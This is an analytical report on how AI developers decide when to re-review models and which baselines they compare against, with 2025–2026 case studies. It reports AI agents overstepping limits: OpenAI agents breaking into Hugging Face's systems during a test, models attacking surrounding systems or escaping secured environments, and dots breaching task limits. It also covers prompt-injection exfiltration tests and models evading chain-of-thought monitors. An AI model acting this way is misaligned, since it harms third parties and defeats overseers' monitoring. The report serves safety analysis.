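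When OpenAI later released GPT-5, it also treated one version, gpt-5-thinking, as High in biology and chemistry, again without definitive evidence. This suggests that OpenAI would soon have reached High anyway, but gpt-5-thinking was a newer model, so the decision can't show how the agent's model would have done without its tools.

So the models' gradual progress explains why a small improvement was enough, and much of that improvement seems to have come from the tools. To separate the two effects properly, someone would have to run SecureBio's search-heavy tests on the same model with its tools off.

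#### What the review did with it

A High classification calls for safeguards but doesn't block release, and OpenAI approved the agent with several. It trained the model to refuse dangerous biology requests. One automated system picked out every conversation about biology, and a second checked those for dangerous content. The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven attacks that could defeat the safeguards on a wide range of requests, and OpenAI reported that it had fixed all seven.

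This is the best example of a developer taking the accumulated change into account. If the reviewers had asked only how much more dangerous the agent was than o3, they could reasonably have answered "slightly" and skipped the extra safeguards. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, praised the decision because OpenAI hadn't waited for definitive evidence. A more critical post, *ChatGPT Agent*, complained that OpenAI didn't say whether it had the security that its framework requires at High, and that outsiders couldn't check such a claim anyway.

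One study in the review looks weak because OpenAI designed it to detect a large effect, so it could have missed a moderate one. OpenAI asked people with science or technical backgrounds outside biology to answer long questions about producing two biological agents, with and without ChatGPT agent. For abrin, the average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. For anthrax, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with.

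OpenAI then used this result to argue that users were unlikely to build up dangerous knowledge from harmless pieces gathered over many sessions. But each quiz lasted 60 minutes. In OpenAI's own account of the threat, an attacker works for weeks or months, so the study provides little evidence about attacks of that length.

The cybersecurity tests also left out part of the product. OpenAI rated the agent as comparable to o3 and below High, but it focused on results without browsing because a model with web access might look up the answers to published challenges. This makes the scores a more meaningful measure of skill, though they are less useful for judging what a person could do with the real product.

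#### The piece OpenAI left out

OpenAI warned that its agent had more tools at once than earlier products, so *prompt injection* (planting instructions in content an agent will read) could do more damage. This problem is much like the invented assistant's.

OpenAI responded by removing or restricting some of the pieces. It launched the agent with ChatGPT's memory off and limited what the terminal could fetch from the internet mainly to images and certain datasets. When the agent was logged into something sensitive, such as an email or bank account, it paused if the user stopped watching. OpenAI also trained the agent to ask before buying anything or sending an email.

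The caution was justified. In one test, attackers tried to make the agent fetch private data and send it to them. The model resisted in 67% of cases, compared with 75% for the version of Operator that ran on o3. OpenAI therefore gave more tools to a model that was worse at resisting this particular attack, although the test didn't include the other safeguards.

OpenAI said it might revisit the limits on memory, the terminal and unsupervised use. If it lifted any of them, the reviewers of that release would need to know why the limit was there and what else had changed since July 2025.

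### Holding models back in 2026

By 2026, the main concern was cybersecurity, and both companies staged access to their strongest models.

| 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time |
| April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners only |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to partners |
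| 7 August | OpenAI says it can't rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity |
| 1 September | OpenAI names Astra its first Critical model |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release Astra |
| 22 September | OpenAI adds GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both rated High |
| 29 September | OpenAI launches dots, always-on agents that run on Astra |
| November | OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers |

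#### From Mythos to Fable

Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview but didn't put the model on sale. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that the company had never done this before and had announced no plans for a commercial release. Anthropic gave access to Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that would use the model to find and fix security flaws. According to *Overview*, an outside summary of the card, Mythos Preview succeeded in 84% of attempts to exploit flaws in a version of the Firefox browser, compared with 15.2% for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

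According to the same summary, the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to hold the model back; Anthropic did so because of a separate judgement about cybersecurity. That is to its credit, but it also means the policy contained no condition Anthropic had to meet before reversing the decision.

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. On the face of it, Anthropic refused to release a product in April, took a couple of intermediate steps and sold it in June, which is the pattern this report asks about.

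Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable has classifiers, automated systems that detect requests about cybersecurity and other risky subjects. When one detects a cybersecurity request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. If this works, the public did not receive in June the ability that Anthropic had withheld in April.

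If the classifiers fail, the public gets slightly more capability than Anthropic withheld, because Mythos 5 is modestly better at cybersecurity than Mythos Preview. The case for the release therefore depends entirely on the classifiers. Anthropic had outsiders, including the UK AI Security Institute, try to break them, and concluded that doing so was extremely difficult, "though not impossible".

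Biology was harder to judge. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The policy's version history (Anthropic, 2023) shows that the company revised this threshold on 26 May, two weeks before the release. A threshold revised so soon before a close decision is hard to count as fixed. Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat more closely, which may well be true, and I have seen no evidence that the old wording would have led to a different result.

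#### From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that Astra might be Critical and that it was pausing internal work on the model unless that work met stricter security rules. OpenAI also had reason for caution because, in a separate incident, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after that incident and held back larger training runs for longer.

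OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began the release two days later. Only selected organisations had access at first, according to OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that users could get help with defensive work such as reviewing code, but that OpenAI blocked them from creating exploits. OpenAI planned to open more advanced work to vetted users through Daybreak, its access programme for security professionals.

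In response to the worry about gradual releases, OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards "with each successive launch" since February. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In a simulated version of the Hugging Face test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

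These are large improvements, but comparisons of this kind can overstate the newer model's advantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the designers of a similar set of trick requests had aimed them at earlier models, so those models could be expected to score lower. Half the requests came from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes the result more convincing.

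Other figures in the card are less flattering:

| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score, cyber requests in chats | 0.928 | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.957 |
| Safety score, simulated cyber tasks for agents | 0.975 | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| Safety score, severe biology requests | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Followed instructions about how to write its reasoning | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% | 23.2% |

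Biology scores improved a lot, but on cyber requests in chats, the shortfall from a perfect score rose from 0.017 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.030 for Astra and 0.043 for GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI called the second increase modest, and the scores don't cover the other safeguards around the model. Still, the cyber results fit a pattern of small declines that each seem tolerable.

The last row worries me more. OpenAI monitors a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs of misbehaviour. A model that can control this text could keep incriminating thoughts out of it. Longer reasoning is harder to control, but even for reasoning of similar length, the share of cases in which the model followed an instruction about its reasoning rose from 1.7% to 16.1% and then 60.9% over three successive releases. Astra, the first model dangerous enough to be Critical, was also the model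 best able to undermine this safeguard, one of several against it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the company's reduced ability to monitor Astra among the most important facts about the launch. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide complex reasoning in unrelated text, and most of its evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors. Monitors that were also given the model's actions did much better. Anthropic reported a milder version of the same trend, with Mythos 5's reasoning denser and harder to interpret than that of its earlier models.

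The developers' reply is therefore partly right. They added safeguards between stages, and some of the gains are big. But one safeguard was getting weaker as the models improved, and readers can't tell how much that matters from an overall claim that safeguards are stronger.

#### Cheaper models close behind

Nineteen days after Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. It rated both High and gave them the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models. This was reasonable on the evidence. When OpenAI asked the models to exploit recently disclosed flaws, Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts and GPT-6 Sol in at most 5.5%. Astra broke out of 10 of 22 secured environments, while GPT-6 Sol broke out of one.

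GPT-6.1 Sol later came close to Astra at lower cost. Such a release is difficult for a threshold-based review to handle. If the model is also close to Astra in cybersecurity, it could fall just below Critical and need fewer safeguards than a model that is barely more capable. It would then matter greatly whether reviewers tested it against the definition of Critical or only noted that it was weaker than a model already on sale.

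A cheaper model can be more dangerous than a slightly more able one, because an attacker with a fixed budget gets more attempts from it. On one test of writing exploits, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3% and GPT-6 Sol scored 22.1%, because the older model used far more text to work through each problem.

### Fourteen months of agents

Individual launches may be the wrong place to look for accumulated change. A comparison of ChatGPT agent with dots, the agents OpenAI launched in September 2026, covers a longer stretch:

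| | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Dots, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | on a task, pausing in sensitive accounts if the user leaves | always on, handling recurring work |
| What it can reach | a browser, a restricted terminal and connected services | its own cloud computer and browser, connected tools, email, text messages and Slack |
| Biology and chemistry | High | High |
| Cybersecurity | below High | Critical |

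If someone had proposed dots in July 2025, with the safeguards of the time, OpenAI would almost certainly have refused. It had just decided that an agent with far weaker cyber skills shouldn't have memory or work unsupervised in someone's email. OpenAI then reached dots through a series of approvals over 14 months.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what else changed. A developer can reasonably change its decisions as it learns more, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and OpenAI had added many protections before launching dots. It sent dots 50,000 simulated emails, including 16,600 attacks, and recorded no successful attacks. Another 2,638 attempts, in which an automated attacker kept refining its message, also failed. Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for permission. OpenAI tightened the rules, retested some scenarios and launched with some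 known vulnerabilities that it considered hard to exploit. These tests differ from the one in which ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of attacks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

This review was much better than the one the invented assistant got. It directly tested the combination of persistence, email and tools, and OpenAI added monitoring for long-running agents. If those safeguards work as well as OpenAI believes, the 2025 reviewers could have accepted the same product with them in place.

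The results give some reason for doubt. In one test, dots did a series of related tasks, and the limits on what they were allowed to do often changed without anyone saying so. OpenAI found moderate breaches of those limits in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. None was severe, but an agent that is always on will do far more than ten tasks.

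OpenAI gave dots the same dangerous-capability ratings it had already given Astra. This makes little difference in cybersecurity, where Astra was already rated Critical, the highest level. In biology, a higher rating was still possible, but the section on dots reports no new biology tests. OpenAI had classified ChatGPT agent as High in biology after tests in which searching and combining sources seemed to account for much of its advantage over o3. Dots can do that kind of work for much longer, but their biology rating is based on tests of Astra done before dots existed.

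## Which changes trigger a new safety review?

Whether OpenAI had to run new biology tests on dots depended on its review trigger. There are two main kinds of trigger. With a *running count*, a developer adds up the changes since the last full assessment and does a new one when the total reaches a set amount. With a *judgement of significance*, someone decides whether each change is big enough to need a review.

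Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all initially used running counts to decide when a new safety assessment was needed. They now rely mainly on judgement about each release, although Anthropic also reports on its models' overall risk every three to six months. Judgement works badly for small updates, because none of them may look significant on its own. New tools were a problem for the old counts, because a tool can make a product more dangerous without making the model more capable.

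### The early counts

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company first ran a quick check on whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. There were two ways to qualify:

- The model's results on automated tests in risky subjects had improved as much as they would with four times the *effective compute*.
- Six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

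Effective compute is a single measure that combines the amount of computation used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. A model has four times the effective compute of an earlier one if it performs as well as the earlier one would have with four times the training computation. A developer could achieve this by using four times as much computation, or twice as much with methods that are twice as efficient. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of general text, but called measuring it an open research question.

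Much of a product's improvement comes after pretraining. Developers *fine-tune* the model (train it further for particular tasks or behaviour) and write better prompts and better software for running it as an agent. Anthropic had no precise way to measure how much these changes helped, so it used the number of months that had passed instead.

Calendar time is a crude measure of how much a product has changed, because six months with one minor fix counts as much as six months of weekly upgrades. But when reviews are scheduled by time, nobody has to decide whether an update matters, and a team can't postpone the review by splitting its work into smaller updates.

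OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework contained similar rules.

| Framework | Increase in effective compute | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | more than 2 times | no fixed period |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months |

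OpenAI's rule was the most demanding on paper. The company also promised tests after any major algorithmic breakthrough and as often as needed to catch "any non-trivial capability change". The team responsible had to report monthly to the company's leadership and board.

The range from 2 to 6 suggests that nobody had strong evidence for a particular number. A count also assumes that danger grows fairly smoothly with whatever the developer counts. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi worried about sudden jumps in ability that developers fail to anticipate. He also warned that a company can satisfy safety requirements as a box-ticking exercise and lose their benefit.

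Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. I find this believable, and it is a real drawback of counting rules. A team that has to repeat a weak test every few months has less time to build a strong one.

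### OpenAI's current rule

OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework in April 2025. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the section on which releases to test has no number in it. It covers any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. A Safeguards Report describes the protections for a deployment and how well they work. OpenAI gives four examples of what the framework covers:

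- every frontier model it plans to release outside the company
- any agent that substantially advances the frontier of ability, including significant agents that only staff use
- a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as publishing the weights, letting customers fine-tune it or adding major features, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply
- an incremental update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

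If it's unclear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of its own leaders, decides.

The general rule is good because it refers to a fixed threshold. But the examples are narrower, and a busy team is more likely to work from them.

The word "unexpectedly" makes this example less likely to catch steady, gradual change. If a model improves by about the same amount every month, the developer will come to expect the improvement, so no update will be unexpectedly significant.

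The example about new features has a better reference point, because the test is whether the existing reports still apply. If reviewers reread those reports each time, they might notice that several small features have together made the reports out of date. But the example starts from a "significant change", so a reviewer who thinks the latest feature is minor may never reread them.

#### Models derived from other models

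A footnote covers models that OpenAI makes from an existing one by fine-tuning it, training a smaller model to imitate it, or *quantizing* it (storing its parameters less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources to run). If OpenAI has determined that the original is below High, the derived model "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

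This is sensible for a single step, because a quantized copy is usually no more capable than the original and a full review of every copy would waste time. The footnote also uses the term "safety measures" rather than "testing", so OpenAI could still test a derived model.

After several releases, OpenAI's exemption could be read as comparing the latest model either with the last one it fully assessed or only with the one immediately before it. The first reading counts all the changes since the last full assessment. Under the second, small increases in capability could add up without another full assessment, much like the small losses of effectiveness that add up across successive drug trials, known as bio-creep.

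The footnote now matters less for OpenAI's strongest models, because OpenAI already rates them High in biology and cybersecurity. For those models, reviewers mostly decide whether an update could reach Critical or whether the existing safeguards no longer suit the product. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards and says that most deployments may need few new ones. Reuse is efficient, but an assessment written for one product can end up supporting many later ones.

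### Anthropic's current rule

Anthropic dropped its compute trigger when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, in force from July 2026, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model the public can use, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. In it, Anthropic assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk, and discusses notable changes in safeguards since the previous report.

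Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, covering its models as a group, rather than with each new model. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks of the same two kinds.

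The fixed reporting schedule helps because many small changes can't postpone the next report. Anthropic also has to consider the total remaining risk, not just the latest increase. As written, this requirement is closer to testing the accumulated change against a limit than anything in OpenAI's rule.

Its main weakness is timing. A Risk Report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic released an update the day after that cut-off and waited the full six months to publish again, customers would have been using the update for about seven months before it appeared in a report.

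In the meantime, Anthropic still publishes system cards for new models, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approves relevant deployment decisions. But a Risk Report can reveal a problem with the accumulated change only after the change has reached users, which is a serious limitation if it includes something Anthropic can't take back.

Under the 2025 rule, Anthropic compared a new model with the last one that had been through a comprehensive assessment. Under the current rule, it compares the model with every model whose risks it has analysed publicly, including in a system card. Each system card can therefore raise the level that the next model has to exceed to trigger a separate analysis. A series of slightly better models might never trigger one, though the next Risk Report would still cover them.

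### Other developers

Google DeepMind has also moved towards judgement. It assesses a new frontier model and then reassesses later versions that have meaningful new capabilities. Four other companies took different approaches in their 2025 frameworks:

| Company | Main rule bearing on updates |
|---|---|
| Amazon | reassess a model before a major update that could meaningfully improve its abilities |
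| Meta | watch for warning signs during development and evaluate further when they appear |
| Microsoft | run quick tests at least every six months, with deeper ones if the results call for them |
| xAI | keep test results within set limits, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests |

The companies may have changed these rules since. Microsoft's is the closest to Anthropic's old time-based rule, and Microsoft intended it to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. A limit like xAI's is useful once someone runs the test, but it doesn't specify when to test again.

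### Ten small updates

Suppose a developer fully assesses a model on 1 January and then updates it on the first of every month from February to November. Each update is equivalent to a 15% increase in effective compute. These gains multiply, so the model reaches 2.01 times January's level after five updates and 4.05 times after ten. The developer's capability threshold is 3 times January's level, which the model passes with the eighth update, at 3.06 times.

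The table applies only the numerical part of each old rule. It assumes that the count restarts after each review and that reviewers measure the model's ability correctly.

| Rule | Updates reviewed | Review that finds the model over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2023: more than 2 times | 5 and 10 | update 10 |
| Google DeepMind 2024: 6 times or 3 months | 3, 6 and 9 | update 9 |
| Anthropic 2025: 4 times or 6 months | 6 | none of the ten |
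| 4 times, with no time limit | 10 | update 10 |
| Judge each update against the previous one | none, if 15% seems minor | none |

If the reviewers in the last row instead compared each update with January's model, they would in effect be keeping a running count.

OpenAI's current framework might or might not catch the eighth update. Its example about incremental updates wouldn't help, because by the eighth month everyone expects a 15% gain. Its general rule should catch the update, which has far more than a plausible chance of reaching the threshold. But reviewers will realise this only if they know how much the model has improved since January.

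Under Anthropic's current rule, a report published on 1 July with a cut-off of 1 June would describe the model after five updates. If the next report came out the following January, it would be the first to cover the eighth update, four months after that update's release. Anthropic would publish something sooner only if it decided that the eighth update was significantly more capable than models it had already analysed.

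#### Leaving a margin

In this example, reviewers find the problem late even under the counting rules. They find it two updates after the model crosses the threshold under OpenAI's 2023 rule, and one update after under Google DeepMind's. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, they review the model in July, when it is at 2.31 times January's level and still below the threshold, and the next review isn't due until the following January.

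A developer can fix this by requiring a safety margin larger than the gap between reviews. Suppose a model passes only if it would need at least six times its effective compute to reach the threshold, and the next review comes before its effective compute has grown fourfold. Then it can't cross the threshold between reviews, provided the measurements are right. Anthropic's original policy used these numbers. January's model would have needed only three times its effective compute to reach the threshold, so the review would have caught the problem before the first update.

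Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to support a precise number. Its 2025 policy instead required the company to argue that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances, and to forecast how much test results would improve before the next round. If a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also allow less than the usual fourfold increase in training before stronger safeguards were in place. A careful reviewer could have used these rules to act in July. But the result would have depended on the quality of an informal forecast, so the old count already relied heavily on judgement.

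#### When one update is a tool

Now suppose the eighth update only gives the model permission to send email, in a product that already has web access and memory. The model's effective compute stays the same, so reviewers who rely on a compute count have no reason to look at this update, even though it completes the joint capability described earlier.

A fixed schedule would eventually trigger a review of the product, but the review would come before the tool's release only by coincidence. A reviewer using judgement may recognise immediately that email access is a significant new feature, which is the best argument for OpenAI's current approach. The approach's examples explicitly include changes that leave the model itself unaltered, which a count of training improvements can't measure.

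A running count is better for catching small increases that add up, while judgement is better for catching a change that supplies a missing piece of a capability, as long as the person judging knows what the other pieces are. I think a developer needs both. It could review any new tool or permission that lets the product act in a new way, and do a full review whenever total improvement or elapsed time reaches a limit.

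### How can a developer tell before testing?

Rules based on significance can be circular. A developer is supposed to evaluate an update if it significantly increases dangerous ability, but may need the evaluation to find out whether it does.

Developers usually handle this by running quick tests on everything and more demanding tests when the quick ones suggest a need. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, automated tests came first, and a model that wasn't notably more capable needed no further testing. Otherwise, Anthropic had to map the likely threats, test a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse, and consider what realistic attackers could add to its capabilities.

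OpenAI has a similar pair of tests. *Scalable Evaluations* are automated, and each has a warning score that OpenAI chose in advance. *Deep dives* are slower and may involve outside experts or laboratory studies. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI can now improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", and wants automated tests that can keep up.

Read literally, though, OpenAI's framework puts the steps in the wrong order for small updates. It requires the automated tests for every model it covers, but it covers an ordinary incremental update only if the update has an unexpectedly significant gain or a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. Someone has to judge whether the update meets either condition before the tests become compulsory. OpenAI may well run the tests on most updates anyway, but the framework doesn't clearly require it to.

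Before developers run dangerous-capability tests, they already know how much training they did, what data they used and what they were trying to improve. They also see results on ordinary tests of coding and science. If an update makes a model much better at finding bugs, they can reasonably suspect that it has become better at exploiting them.

The wording of a rule can make it easier to act on this kind of suspicion. Amazon's rule applied to major updates that "could" improve a model's abilities, and OpenAI's general rule requires only a plausible chance, so reviewers can apply either one before they have results. But they can't be sure that an update has brought an unexpectedly large gain until someone has measured it.

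#### Small changes are hard to measure

Tests with few questions have limited precision. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and each update raises its true success rate by 2 percentage points. If the developer uses 100 new questions each time, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 14 points between two versions, so the developer would be unlikely to detect the gain from one update. After ten updates, the gain would be 20 points, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

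Even when reviewers cannot measure the change from a single step, they can detect the accumulated change by comparing the product with the last fully assessed version. They could also use more questions, or give both versions the same ones, but they would still need to keep and consult the old results.

Risk is harder to judge once models pass most of the quick tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the company's models have reached this point in biology. Anthropic therefore can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a longer laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

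If every new version passes the quick tests, those tests no longer help the developer choose which versions to send for slow testing. It has to send all of them or find another way to choose. Anthropic responded by applying its stronger safeguards as a precaution, and OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent. Once those safeguards are in place, the exact point at which the model crossed that threshold matters less. But the developer still has to notice when later updates approach the next threshold, and it needs tests hard enough to distinguish between those updates.

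#### When the model hasn't changed

A product can also become more dangerous without a release. Users may discover a better way to prompt a model, or build better software around it. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single attempt to elicit a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what it can do. Its 2023 framework described a hypothetical case in which staff discovered a much more effective prompting technique and raised their forecast for a model in training to Critical.

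A rule that requires a review only when the latest change is significant can't catch capability gains from new ways of using an existing model, because there is no change to judge. Anthropic's old policy allowed for such gains by applying the preliminary check to existing models as well as new ones, and by counting improvements in prompting and agent software. OpenAI says it watches for new techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed, which is the right aim but has no deadline.

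### Has OpenAI published its new framework?

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. As of early December 2026, there was no clear sign that OpenAI had published the new version. The April 2025 version therefore remains the best public guide to what triggers a review at OpenAI, though the company's internal practice may have changed.

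In that 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. When it gave Astra that rating on 1 September, it discussed the safeguards required for Critical models in the announcement but still linked to its April 2025 post on the framework. OpenAI had stated an expectation and had already begun the rewrite, so it hadn't necessarily broken a promise, but it released its most dangerous model to date before outsiders could read the new rules. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, does depend on compute thresholds set by law.

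OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. This could bring back a running count. The idea builds on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The proposal is for the industry, and no one has adopted it as a rule.

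OpenAI would base the thresholds on *perplexity* and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gave every word that came next a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity would be 8, and if the probability were 1 in 4, it would be 4. A set level of perplexity could serve as the kind of fixed limit described earlier.

But perplexity misses much the same gains as effective compute does. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that Pachocki acknowledges the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

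Giving a model an email account doesn't make it better at predicting text either. The "other evaluations" would have to cover both the tools and the improvements made after pretraining. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, it dealt with improvements made after pretraining by requiring a new review after a set number of months.

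## What is each release compared with?

Once something triggers a review, the reviewers have to choose a baseline, and their choice can decide the result. AI developers mainly use their own previous release, the products rivals already offer, or the tools people had in some fixed year.

Suppose a developer estimates how often a novice would succeed at a dangerous laboratory task with different kinds of help. With the new model, the figure is 25%.

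| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Increase from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 5% | 20 points |
| Best rival product | 20% | 5 points |
| Developer's previous model | 22% | 3 points |

All three increases are accurate, but reviewers who see 3 points are much more likely to approve the model than reviewers who see 20. If the developer and its rivals keep improving by 3 points per release, the lower two figures stay the same, while the increase over 2021 grows to 23, 26 and 29 over the next three releases.

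A previous release is a poor baseline because small steps can add up unnoticed, as in the earlier example of six releases. A rival's product is a poor baseline because it can change while the developer does nothing. If a model adds 5 points of risk compared with a rival's product, and the rival then releases an equally dangerous model, the first model no longer adds any risk by this measure.

A baseline of 2021 tools stays the same, but reviewers who use it still have to decide how large an increase over it is acceptable, and stick to that limit.

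### OpenAI's mixture

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses all three baselines, for different decisions:

| Question | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Is a model High in biology and chemistry? | tools available in 2021 |
| Is it High in AI self-improvement? | OpenAI's own researchers in 2024 |
| Is it High in cybersecurity? | "existing bottlenecks", with no year |
| Does a model derived from another need more safeguards? | the earlier model |
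| Are the safeguards good enough? | partly, the risk from rivals' models |

OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help with creating known threats, beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so this baseline excludes it and all later tools. Reviewers therefore can't dismiss a new model's help because last year's model gave nearly as much. The baseline is consistent with how OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, when it treated several small gains as one larger one.

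Testers need a comparison group that works without modern AI, but this baseline is getting harder to maintain. Ordinary search engines now give AI-written answers, and many volunteers will already have learned things from chatbots.

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold has a less fixed baseline. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. Once one AI model has removed a bottleneck, a reviewer could argue that the bottleneck no longer exists for the next model to remove. Better defences could also raise the standard for a reasonably hardened target, so that a model needs more skill to qualify as High. OpenAI hasn't obviously exploited this vagueness, and it paused some work on Astra when it thought the model might be Critical.

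### The adjustment clause

Section 4.3 of the framework covers what happens if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

1. OpenAI assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
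2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this provision when it appeared. The conditions answer part of the objection, because OpenAI can't make the change secretly or use the clause to become the least careful developer.

The clause protects less against a series of changes than against a single one. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases a comparable model whose safeguards stop 80%. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 85%. If another rival then released a comparable model at 60%, OpenAI could go down to 65%. Both reductions would meet all three conditions, provided OpenAI judged each time that attackers could do as much harm with the rival's model anyway.

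The clause also does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rivals improve theirs. A temporary lapse by one company could therefore lead to a lasting reduction in safeguards at another.

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a product's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the product's capabilities, how well the safeguards work and "the baseline risk from other deployments". The framework doesn't attach the three conditions to this judgement, so a reviewer could give some weight to rivals' releases without anyone announcing an adjustment.

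By contrast, OpenAI recently held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards, which do not depend on how careless a rival is.

OpenAI's May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework repeats the 2021 baseline for biology and has no clause on adjusting to rivals. But its lowest cybersecurity tier includes models whose help is "equivalent to publicly available resources", and those resources improve whenever someone publishes a better model. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, so that framework's adjustment clause presumably remains in force until the company publishes its rewrite.

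### Before AI or after it

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, sorts baselines into two groups. A *pre-AI* baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI* baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

The paper reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which kind of baseline they used. It warns that with post-AI baselines, each model may seem to add an acceptable amount of risk while the total risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers state their baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it gets too high. The last recommendation is the hardest to follow because no single developer controls the total risk.

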